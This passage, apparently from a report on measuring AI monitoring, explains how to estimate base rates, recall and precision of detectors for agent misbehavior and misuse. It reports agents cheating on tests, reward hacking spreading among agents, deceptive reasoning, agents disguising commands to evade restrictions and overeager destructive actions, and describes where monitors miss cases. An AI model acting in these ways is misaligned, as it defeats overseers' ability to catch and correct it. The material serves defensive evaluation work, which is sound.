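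The unit of counting can matter even more. Suppose a log covers 10,000 agent sessions by 2,000 users, with 40 actions in each session. Reviewers find 30 harmful actions in 10 sessions by 4 users.

| Unit | Harmful | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 30 | 400,000 | 0.0075% |
| Session | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| User | 4 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The base rate per user is 27 times the base rate per action. A team that blocks single actions needs the per-action rate, while a team that suspends accounts needs the per-user rate. UK AISI's monitor labels whole runs and individual actions, so its results can be counted by run or by action.

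The unit can also change what counts as a success. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes testing deepfake defenses on whole calls instead of single clips. A defense gets credit only if it stops the victim from doing what the caller wants, so a detector that recognizes the fake voice after the victim has sent the money has missed the attack. An agent monitor's recall would similarly fall if the team stopped counting alerts that came after the damage.

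Rates from test scenarios can't be used as a base rate for deployment. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, and Faisal gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average weights every scenario equally, regardless of how often real tasks resemble it. Suppose 1 in 100 real sessions offered a similar opportunity to cheat, and agents cheated in those sessions as often as in the tests and never in others. The base rates would then be 0.008%, 0.08% and 0.63%. The true share of such sessions could be very different.

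An agent's environment also affects how often it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six models, with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If agents in a deployment read each other's work, the base rate could therefore rise quickly without any change to the model.

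### Estimating the base rate from the flagged share

The share of traffic that a detector flags contains some information about the base rate. Call the flagged share f. It consists of true alerts and false ones:

f = πR + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect screening tests:

π = (f − F) / (R − F)

Suppose a detector flags 1.1% of sessions and has a recall of 90%. The estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

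| False-positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.22% |
| 1.0% | 0.11% |
| 1.1% | 0 |
| 1.2% | −0.11% |

If the team assumes a false-positive rate of 1.0% but the true rate is 1.1%, the estimate of 0.11% comes entirely from false alerts. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false-positive rate. A negative estimate may be due to chance, or the team may have measured the error rates on traffic unlike its own.

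Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, suggest ruling out error rates that would imply impossible results. In the example, the false-positive rate can't exceed 1.1%, the share of sessions flagged, unless the detector flags misbehavior less often than harmless sessions. If the false-positive rate were zero, the base rate would be 1.1% / 0.9, or about 1.2%. A team that trusts only its recall figure can therefore conclude that the base rate is between 0 and about 1.2%.

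Edwards and colleagues also show how imprecise the estimate can be. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had compared the test with a more reliable one and found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for the test's errors gave a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with anything from no infections to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the specificity, because the comparison study included only 32 women without HIV.

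Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers. In the notation used here, the variance of the estimated base rate is approximately

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + π² R(1 − R)/m₁ ] / (R − F)²

where n is the number of sessions the detector scored, m₀ is the number of labeled negatives used to measure the false-positive rate, and m₁ is the number of labeled positives used to measure recall. When misbehavior is rare, π² is tiny and the term for the false-positive rate dominates. In the example with a base rate of 0.11%, uncertainty about recall would add a standard error of only about 0.005 percentage points with 50 labeled positives. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate would add 0.11 points even with 10,000 labeled negatives, which is as large as the estimate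 itself. Reducing that to a quarter of the estimate would take 160,000 negatives.

Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot set, with perhaps ten cases of each class, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. For this detector, the best division would be roughly 300 negatives for every positive.

Standard confidence intervals can also be too narrow when the condition is rare. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) simulated surveys in which 1% of people had antibodies and the test had 99% sensitivity and specificity. In 200 simulated surveys that used a more elaborate version of the estimate, only 59% of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

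The Rogan–Gladen correction fails if the detector flags nothing, because the estimate then can't be above zero, whatever the real defect rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a coffee brand's ordering agent using generated conversations. The system's automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 defects.

In this case, the problem was that a language model judged each conversation, but its judgment had no effect on the automatic check, which failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and the check passed every one. A team whose detector raises no alerts should therefore test it on a few known positives before concluding that its traffic is clean.

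### Youden's J and the choice of detector

The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen estimate, R − F, is a common measure of test quality called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags misbehavior and harmless cases at the same rate. Balanced accuracy contains the same information, since it equals (J + 1) / 2.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing language-model judges by this measure. They consider a judge used to compare how often different models misbehave. The difference between two models' flagged shares is J times the difference between their true rates, so a judge with a J of 0.5 would make a gap of 4 percentage points look like 2.

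In one example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge A has a recall of 76% and a false-positive rate of 15%, for a J (recall minus false-positive rate) of 0.61. Judge B has a recall of 57% and a false-positive rate of 8%, for a J of 0.49. B has the higher accuracy and F1, but Collot and colleagues prefer A. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, they selected judges by balanced accuracy, which orders judges the same way as J, and found the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% when selecting by accuracy and 61.7% by F1.

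The simulated models misbehaved in 1% to 50% of cases, and the advice is less suitable for lower rates. J weights a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of the false-positive rate equally. In a million sessions with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a point of recall is 10 real cases, while a point of the false-positive rate is about 10,000 false alerts.

Those extra alerts also add noise to the estimated base rate. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a J of 0.89, while one with 50% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate has a J of only 0.50. But if the error rates are known exactly and 1 in 1,000 sessions is misbehavior, the second detector's estimate has less than a fifth of the variance of the first's. Choosing a threshold by maximizing J, as Collot and colleagues recommend, could therefore be a mistake for a detector of rare misbehavior.

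### Verification bias

Most teams review the sessions their detector flags and few others. A random sample of flagged sessions is enough to measure precision, but it can't be used to estimate how many cases the detector misses. Calculating the detector's accuracy only from reviewed sessions leads to what medical researchers call verification bias. In medicine, it arises when patients who screen positive are more likely than others to get the definitive test, and researchers calculate accuracy only from those who got it.

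*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

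The correction scales the biopsy results in each group up to the group's full size. If the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, there are 50/75 × 100 ≈ 67 cancers among the patients with abnormal scans and 5/40 × 400 = 50 among those with normal scans. The scan's sensitivity is then 67/117, or 57%.

This correction, named after Begg and Greenes, requires that the decision to do a biopsy depend only on the scan result and other recorded information. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) had little data for the correction from a prostate cancer study that gave 403 men three screening tests each. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because software had found a lesion on his scan. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to do the definitive test on a random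 share of people with negative results. Doctors may hesitate to biopsy healthy people, but an AI developer can read a random sample of unflagged logs if its privacy rules allow it.

The developer should review flagged and unflagged sessions with equal care. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for patients with positive results than for those with negative results inflates both sensitivity and specificity. The developer would make the same mistake by having experts read every flagged session closely but using a cheap language model for a quick check of the others.

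### A two-part audit of a million sessions

A two-part audit takes separate random samples of flagged and unflagged sessions. Suppose a detector scores 1,000,000 sessions and flags 10,000. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged sessions and 2,000 of the others.

| | Sessions | Reviewed | Real cases found | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 495 |
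| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 51 | 1,495 |

Precision is 50/500, or 10%. The estimated base rate is 1,495 in a million, or 0.15%, and the estimated recall is 1,000/1,495, or 67%. The false-positive rate is about 9,000/998,505, or 0.90%. Calculating recall directly from the reviewed sessions would give 50/51, or 98%, another example of verification bias.

The audit measures precision and the false-positive rate much better than recall and the base rate. The 95% interval for precision runs from 7.5% to 13%, and the one for the false-positive rate from 0.87% to 0.93%. But the estimate of missed cases comes from a single session. Finding 1 case in 2,000 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.0013% and 0.28%, so the detector could have missed anywhere from 13 to 2,755 cases. If we treat the 1,000 true alerts as exact, recall could be anywhere from 27% to 99%, and the base rate anywhere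 from 0.10% to 0.38%.

The recall estimate depends heavily on chance. It would have been 100% if the sample of 2,000 unflagged sessions had contained no cases, 50% with two, and 40% with three. If the detector really missed 495 cases, a sample of that size would contain none of them about 37% of the time. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. One study of a cervical cancer test found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

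Reviewing 2,500 sessions chosen at random from all traffic would be worse for most purposes. The sample would include only about 25 flagged sessions, which is too few to measure precision. It would contain about four real cases of misbehavior, two or three of them flagged.

If reviewers read ten times as many unflagged sessions and found 10 cases in 20,000, the estimated recall would still be 67%, but the interval would shrink to between 52% and 81%.

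Some sessions will be unavailable because users deleted them or opted out of review. Edwards and colleagues had a similar gap in their HIV survey, where 19 of the 244 pregnant women refused the test. They gave more weight to tested women who resembled those who refused, and the estimate rose from 2.4% to 2.5%. This weighting corrects only for differences the researchers have recorded. People who misuse an AI system may be especially likely to delete their sessions, and the auditors may have no data that identifies them.

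### Sampling unflagged sessions by score

Unflagged sessions with scores just below the threshold are more likely to contain misbehavior than those with very low scores, so reviewers can find more missed cases by sampling those near the threshold more heavily. To avoid exaggerating the number of misses, they weight each reviewed session by one divided by its chance of selection, just as training examples can be weighted to undo oversampling.

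Suppose 40,000 of the 990,000 unflagged sessions have scores fairly close to the threshold, and the team can afford 20,000 reviews.

| Score | Sessions | Reviewed | Weight | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the threshold | 40,000 | 5,000 | 8 | 54 | 432 |
| Lower | 950,000 | 15,000 | 63.3 | 1 | 63 |

The estimates are still 495 misses and 67% recall, but the interval for recall is narrower. It runs from about 55% to 73%, compared with 52% to 81% when the 20,000 sessions were chosen without regard to score.

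With only 2,000 reviews, sampling by score helps less. If the team reviewed 500 of the sessions close to the threshold and 1,500 of the rest, it might find 5 cases in the first group and none in the second. Those 5 cases would show that the detector misses a fair number of cases, and would lower the upper end of the interval for recall from 99% to about 88%. The lower end would stay near 26%, because 1,500 sessions are too few to rule out a large number of misses among the other 950,000.

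Neglecting the low scores is therefore risky. Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients, of whom 10% had the disease, and gave the definitive test to about 10% of them all. A patient's chance of getting the definitive test rose from 0.6% in the lowest tenth of screening scores to 34% in the highest. The screening test's true AUROC was 0.750, but five repetitions on the same patients gave corrected values from 0.550 to 0.852. They calculated that the study was about as precise as one that gave the definitive test to 100 patients.

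Reviewers must also choose sessions at random within each band of scores. If they pick sessions that look interesting or that users complained about, a session's chance of selection depends on whether misbehavior occurred, and the weights no longer correct for the sampling. The team can still use complaints by putting every session with a complaint in a separate group, reviewing the whole group and giving each session in it a weight of 1.

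### When a review finds no cases

If an event never occurs in n independent cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. At a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

A test with 30,000 negatives, the minimum for showing that a false-positive rate is below 0.01%, would often fail even if the detector were good enough. With a true rate of 0.005%, half the limit, the chance of seeing no false alerts is only 22%. The number of negatives needed rises with each false alert:

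| False alerts | Negatives needed to show a rate below 0.01% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

This test takes little human labor on real traffic, because an unflagged session can't be a false positive, so reviewers need to read only the flagged ones. If 1 in 1,000 sessions contains misbehavior, a sample of 30,000 contains about 30 real cases. With a false-positive rate near 0.01%, the detector would add about 3 false positives, so reviewers would read a few dozen sessions at most.

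Putting an upper limit on the number of misses requires reading many more sessions. If the 2,000 unflagged sessions in the audit had contained no misbehavior, the upper limit from the rule of three would be 3/2,000 × 990,000 = 1,485 missed cases, so recall could be as low as 40%. To show that recall is at least 90%, given 1,000 true alerts, the team would need to read about 27,000 unflagged sessions and find no misbehavior. A detector with a recall of exactly 90% would almost certainly fail that test, since 27,000 sessions would contain about three of its misses.

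### Reviewer error

A few reviewer mistakes can distort the estimate of recall. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions as misbehavior. Among the 2,000 unflagged sessions, they would report an average of two false cases in addition to the real one. The estimated number of misses would triple to 1,485, and the estimated recall would fall from 67% to 40%. A second reviewer should therefore check every case found among the unflagged sessions, which takes little time because there are so few cases. In one batch that Zhang and colleagues studied, reviewers reported 147 suspected problems, and a second check confirmed only 85.

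Checking reported cases doesn't recover the ones that reviewers overlook. If reviewers recognize only half of the misbehavior in both flagged and unflagged traffic, the audit's estimate of recall is still right, but the true precision is 20%, not the estimated 10%, and the true base rate is twice the estimate. If they recognize all the flagged cases but only half of the unflagged ones, the true recall is 50%, not the estimated 67%. The second pattern is a serious risk because subtle misbehavior is probably hard for both detectors and people to recognize.

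Comparing two reviewers' independent labels can give some idea of how much each reviewer misses. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations without seeing the automatic judge's scores. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, 8 of which the first had also flagged. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but they would have agreed on 74% by chance because both labeled most conversations free of defects. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, was 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

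The person who found 9 defects had caught only 8 of the 15 that the other person found. High overall agreement can therefore hide many misses, much as high accuracy can for a detector. Keeping the detector's scores from reviewers is also good practice, because a reviewer who knows a session was flagged may look harder for a problem.

Language models can do some of the reviewing if the team measures their errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs. On a calibration set, the model correctly judged 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%, and that much uncertainty would make the correction useless for a behavior that occurs once in a thousand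 sessions. A language-model reviewer may also miss the same cases as a language-model detector, which would make the estimated recall too high.

The researchers calculated their intervals by resampling whole papers, since comments on the same paper are related. An audit of AI traffic should resample whole users for the same reason.

### Changes over time

An audit describes the traffic, the detector and the monitored model at the time of sampling. Applying the measured error rates to later traffic can produce false trends. Suppose an audit finds a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1.0%, and the flagged share later rises from 1.1% to 1.2%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of the base rate doubles from 0.11% to 0.22%. Misbehavior may have doubled, or it may have stayed the same while the false-positive rate rose to 1.1%.

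Reviewing a fresh sample of alerts would distinguish between these explanations. Precision would rise from about 9% to 17% if misbehavior had doubled, but fall to about 8% if only the false-positive rate had changed. A sample of 300 alerts would therefore contain roughly 51 real cases under the first explanation and 25 under the second.

A new version of the monitored model can change a detector's error rates as well as the base rate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions. Its Youden's J was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler shows that using error rates from one model to correct another's results can make the worse model look better and produce an interval that excludes the true value. A team that upgrades its model should therefore remeasure the detector's error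 rates before comparing rates of misbehavior between versions.

Regular small audits are safer than one large audit, which soon goes out of date. They make precision easy to track. Each sample contains so few misses that the team must combine several months of audits to estimate recall, and it can do so only if neither the model nor the detector changed much over those months.

### Reporting over a range of base rates

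A team that can't determine the base rate can still use a range, as King and Zeng did in their later work. For example, a well-calibrated detector trained on a balanced set might give a session a raw score of 0.99. The audit put the base rate between 0.10% and 0.38%, so prior correction gives a probability of misbehavior between 9% and 27%. A team that reviews every session with a probability above 5% can review this one without knowing the base rate more precisely.

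The same approach works for precision. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision at stated base rates, and a range of base rates is more useful than a single borrowed one, such as the 8% in *PreAct-Bench*. A team that has measured precision on its own traffic can estimate it at a new base rate without knowing the current one, by multiplying the odds that an alert is true by the expected ratio of new to current odds of misbehavior. The table starts from the audited precision of 10% and assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

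| Base rate compared with the audited traffic | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.1% | 0.8–1.5% |
| One third | 3.6% | 2.6–4.7% |
| The same | 10% | 7.5–13% |
| Three times | 25% | 20–31% |
| Ten times | 53% | 45–60% |

These intervals cover only the random error from sampling 500 alerts. Moving the detector to another product could also change its error rates, and the team would then need a new sample of alerts.

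### What a detector report should state

A good report gives the raw counts behind every percentage, so that readers can calculate other measures and check the intervals. It also identifies the traffic precisely enough for someone else to judge whether it resembles their own. For the two-part audit, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition and unit | Sessions in which the agent took a harmful action the user had not authorized |
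| Traffic | 1,000,000 sessions, with dates, products, and any exclusions |
| Versions | Monitored model, detector and threshold |
| Flagged | 10,000 sessions (1.0%) |
| Review of flagged sessions | 50 real cases in 500, chosen at random |
| Review of unflagged sessions | 1 real case in 2,000, chosen at random |
| Precision | 10% (7.5–13%) |
| False-positive rate | 0.90% (0.87–0.93%) |
| Base rate | 0.15% (0.10–0.38%) |
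| Recall | 67% (27–99%) |
| Reviewers | Number per session, what they could see, and how often they agreed |

If the team sampled by score, the report should give the number of samples and the probability of selection for each score band. It should also give the false-positive rate for each important kind of harmless traffic, so that readers can reweight the rates.

Many developers have only a constructed test set, but they can still report the four counts from the table of outcomes, the sample share, how they obtained the positives and negatives, recall at one or more low false-positive rates, and precision at several plausible base rates. A developer who has reviewed no unflagged traffic should say that recall in deployment is unknown.

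## What detectors do on real traffic and what false alarms cost

Developers have published some figures from detectors running on real traffic, but most accounts include only one or two of the entries a full detector report needs. The most common figure is the share of traffic flagged.

### What a flag rate establishes

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system, Constitutional Classifiers++, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored real conversations without blocking them. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version.

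Even if every flag was wrong, this flag rate would mean a false-positive rate of only about 0.05%, but precision also depends on the base rate of harmful exchanges. If 10 exchanges in a million were harmful and the system caught 90% of them, 9 of the 500 flags would be right, for a precision of 1.8%. If 400 in a million were harmful, the same recall and flag rate would give a precision of 72%. Precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate, so with 10 harmful exchanges in a million it would be at most 2%.

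A detector can flag very few transcripts and still find no attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting had disabled both the filter and its logs, so this traffic had produced no alerts. After discovering the problem, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about 9 in a million. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and red-teaming explained most of the rest. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and found no misuse that gave an attacker usable help. The detector may have been very precise at recognizing dangerous biology, even though none of the transcripts it flagged led to an attacker.

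A working detector can also raise no alerts. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that a monitor for silent failures in a live agent system raised none in 12 days. Its precision was therefore undefined (zero divided by zero), and the researchers' preregistered protocol barred them from reporting a number. They could conclude only that switching the monitor on had not caused many false alarms.

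### Alerts that analysts have judged

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents on employees' computers at Uber. The monitor has run for over ten months and processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Analysts labeled the sessions it sent them.

| Label | Share of alerts | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 34% | Passwords and access keys exposed outside the company |
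| Real but not malicious | 17% | Uber's own security teams and penetration tests |
| False | 49% | Complicated sessions, such as analysis of a large codebase |

Precision is therefore 34% for a team that wants only real incidents, and 51% for a team that also counts penetration tests as correct detections. These percentages aren't enough to calculate recall or the false-positive rate, which also requires the number of alerts.

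On the researchers' own benchmark, the same system caught 28 of 42 attacks and flagged none of 260 harmless tasks, for a precision of 100%. Li and colleagues say they designed the benchmark to cover many kinds of attack, not to match how often each occurs. At Uber, leaked credentials are fairly common and most other attacks are extremely rare. The researchers also say that many alerts labeled false were cautious referrals of complicated sessions, which analysts then cleared.

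This explanation is plausible, and the benchmark is also too small to rule out many false alarms. Even with no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, or about 115 false alerts a day at 10,000 daily sessions. GPT-4 wrote some of the harmless tasks, so they may also have been easier than employees' real work.

High precision on real traffic is possible when the target has a distinctive form. Uber added a filter that searches prompts for strings that look like credentials. It flagged 212 unique strings, of which 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97%. That figure counts each string once, however often it appeared. Li and colleagues note that such simple checks fail on attacks that require understanding context.

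Conventional security teams also have to decide which alerts count as real. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security center that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were successful attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason.

### A cyber-misuse probe on ordinary coding sessions

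A detector can produce fewer false alarms in ordinary use than in its test. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They set thresholds to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation sessions, then used the same thresholds in every later test. The table shows the share of harmless sessions the probe flagged.

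| Harmless sessions | 1% setting | 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic red-team campaign | 0.21% | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| Whole test set, including purchased data | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| 3,217 real coding sessions from SWE-chat | 0.09% | 0.56% |

The probe's false-positive rate on ordinary coding sessions in SWE-chat was about a tenth of its rate on the whole test set. If 1 in 1,000 sessions were harmful and the probe caught 80% of them, as it did in the test at the 1% setting, its precision would be 7.6% at the test set's false-positive rate and 47% at SWE-chat's. The 47% estimate is uncertain because the probe flagged only three SWE-chat sessions. The 95% interval for the SWE-chat false-positive rate gives a precision from about 23% to 81%.

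The synthetic sessions were easier than the deployment data in both respects. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic sessions but only 72.7% of harmful deployment sessions. The deployment data aren't typical traffic either, since about 45% of the test sessions contained something harmful. They probably include many sessions that someone had a reason to collect. SWE-chat is more useful for estimating false alarms among programmers, but its harmless sessions provide no evidence about recall.

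### OpenAI's monitoring reports

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI estimates, before releasing a model, how often it will misbehave. The researchers take recent user conversations, have the new model write the next reply, and measure how often the replies are bad. After the release, they repeat the measurement on live traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety report for that model, forecasts that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate the harassment policy. The remaining 466 violations per million outputs are a useful indication of how rare some misbehavior is. But an automated grader with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would report about as many violations even if there were none. Repeating the measurement after release tests the forecast but not the grader's accuracy, because OpenAI uses the same measurement system both times.

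OpenAI has also published precision and recall for a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. According to a summary of the company's GPT-5 report by AEI, an American think tank, the monitor found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from the o3 model and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. Its precision was 81% and its recall 84%.

The monitor can't have that precision on both models if its error rates are the same on each. If the precision was measured on o3's responses, the false-positive rate would be about 1%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would put deception at 4.6% for o3 and 1.4% for GPT-5-thinking. Precision on GPT-5-thinking would be only 55%, because its deception is rarer. The drop in deception from o3 to GPT-5-thinking would also be larger than the drop in the share of responses flagged.

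OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of models running customers' agents. The monitor can automatically stop some conversations sent through OpenAI's Responses interface, but for others it can only send an alert. It does not cover requests through the older Chat Completions interface, so a company using that interface would receive no alerts even if its agents misbehaved.

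Coverage of OpenAI's own coding agents is far more complete. The company reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking monitored 99.9% of this traffic and that people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported, plus other cases such as agents disguising commands to get past restrictions. OpenAI had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming. The 99.9% is the share of traffic the monitor reads, not the share of misbehavior it catches. Matching employees' reports is a weak test of recall, since employees can report only what they notice.

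### Two-stage screening

Most of these systems use a detector that needs little computation to select cases for one that needs more. In Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a fine-tuned language model. The final score is a weighted average of both detectors' log-odds. Cunningham and colleagues report that this takes about one fortieth of the computation of their earlier design, which ran a language model on every exchange. Kramár and colleagues, who tested similar two-stage systems, report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google runs in Gemini.

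Two stages can greatly improve precision if they make different mistakes. Suppose 1 in 10,000 cases is misbehavior and each stage has a recall of 95%. On all traffic, the false-positive rate is 5% for the first stage and 1% for the second. The table shows the results for a million cases.

| | Real cases | Harmless cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
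| Flagged by both, if errors are independent | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Flagged by both, if the second stage passes a tenth of the first's false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

In the last row, the second stage still has a false-positive rate of 1% on all traffic, but half of its false positives are cases that the first stage also wrongly flagged. If all of them were, precision would be 0.9%. Such overlap is likely because a harmless penetration test can look like an attack to any detector.

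Overlap among the misses has the opposite effect. With independent errors, the two stages catch 90% of the misbehavior. If the second stage missed only cases that the first had already missed, they would catch 95%. Ideally, the two detectors would flag the same misbehavior but different harmless cases. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a language model were less correlated than those of two language models, but they measured this on attempted attacks, so the result doesn't show how much the detectors' false alarms overlap on ordinary traffic.

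*Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of attacks on websites, found false alarms concentrated on particular services. One fast model escalated none of the harmless requests made to 11 of the 21 services but 88% of those made to another, whose software kept sending a stray pair of brackets. A team could exempt that service, but the exemption would also hide attacks that looked the same. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that such exemptions accumulate in collections of detection rules and tend to stay.

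The fast model in *Escalate or Close* could also raise an alarm without consulting the slower model. On a service with ten million requests a day, where 1 in 1,000 is an attack, the fast model would send about 60,500 requests to the slower model and raise about 31,000 false alarms directly. Making the slower model more accurate wouldn't remove those false alarms, because the requests that trigger them never reach it.

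Every stage can also discard real cases. In Claude Code, Anthropic instructed the first stage to err toward blocking and the second to reason carefully about whatever the first flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed all but about 1 in 21 of the first stage's false alarms. If 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, the second stage would raise precision from about 1% to 17%, but it would also more than double the share of dangerous actions missed. With only 52 real examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a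 set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

A network-security experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found a worse trade-off. A language model reviewed alerts and closed the ones it considered harmless, which cut false alarms from 33 a day to about 3. But it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts for which it was given evidence of an attack. The share of attacks with at least one open alert fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

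### How much precision is enough

Li and colleagues argue that competing detectors, which flagged 12% to 15% of harmless tasks in their benchmark, are unsuitable for deployment because each false alarm triggers an expensive investigation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), on agents that wrongly report success, concludes that a detector with 50% precision can help people decide which cases to read but shouldn't act on its own.

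Too many alerts can also make reviewers careless. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

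The testers were approving routine requests in a practice environment, so trained analysts reviewing alerts would probably do better. Still, the share of dangerous commands stopped depends heavily on how the monitor's and the testers' decisions are combined. A rule that required a person to confirm every block would have stopped only the 137 dangerous commands (13%) that both the monitor and the testers blocked, while a rule that let either one block would have stopped 943 (90%).

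In other settings, alerts can be quick to review and a missed attack can do serious harm. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a detector of malicious software packages at a company for 37 days. The researchers chose a threshold with a 90% detection rate and an expected false-positive rate of 10%. The detector produced 46 false alerts, or 1.24 a day, which an engineer could check in a few minutes. Precision was zero because no attacks occurred, but the detector gave the company protection against a serious attack for very little work.

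For PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, the same researchers chose a false-positive rate of 0.1% because the volume is much higher, which produced 2.18 false alerts a day. The two false-positive rates differ by a factor of 100 but create a similar amount of work. A team should therefore consider the number of alerts per reviewer as well as precision.

An extremely imprecise first stage can still be useful when a language model reviews what it flags. Anthropic searched about 481 million test and training transcripts for cybersecurity incidents involving its models. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about. At one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, human review would have been impossible. Finding all four is encouraging but compatible with a recall as low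 as 47%.

Low precision is therefore tolerable if reviewers, human or automated, can handle the volume and still recognize real cases. A team can check this by planting known cases of misbehavior in the review queue, as Anthropic did with its testers. If reviewers miss most of the planted cases, the team should send fewer alerts or change how people review them.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

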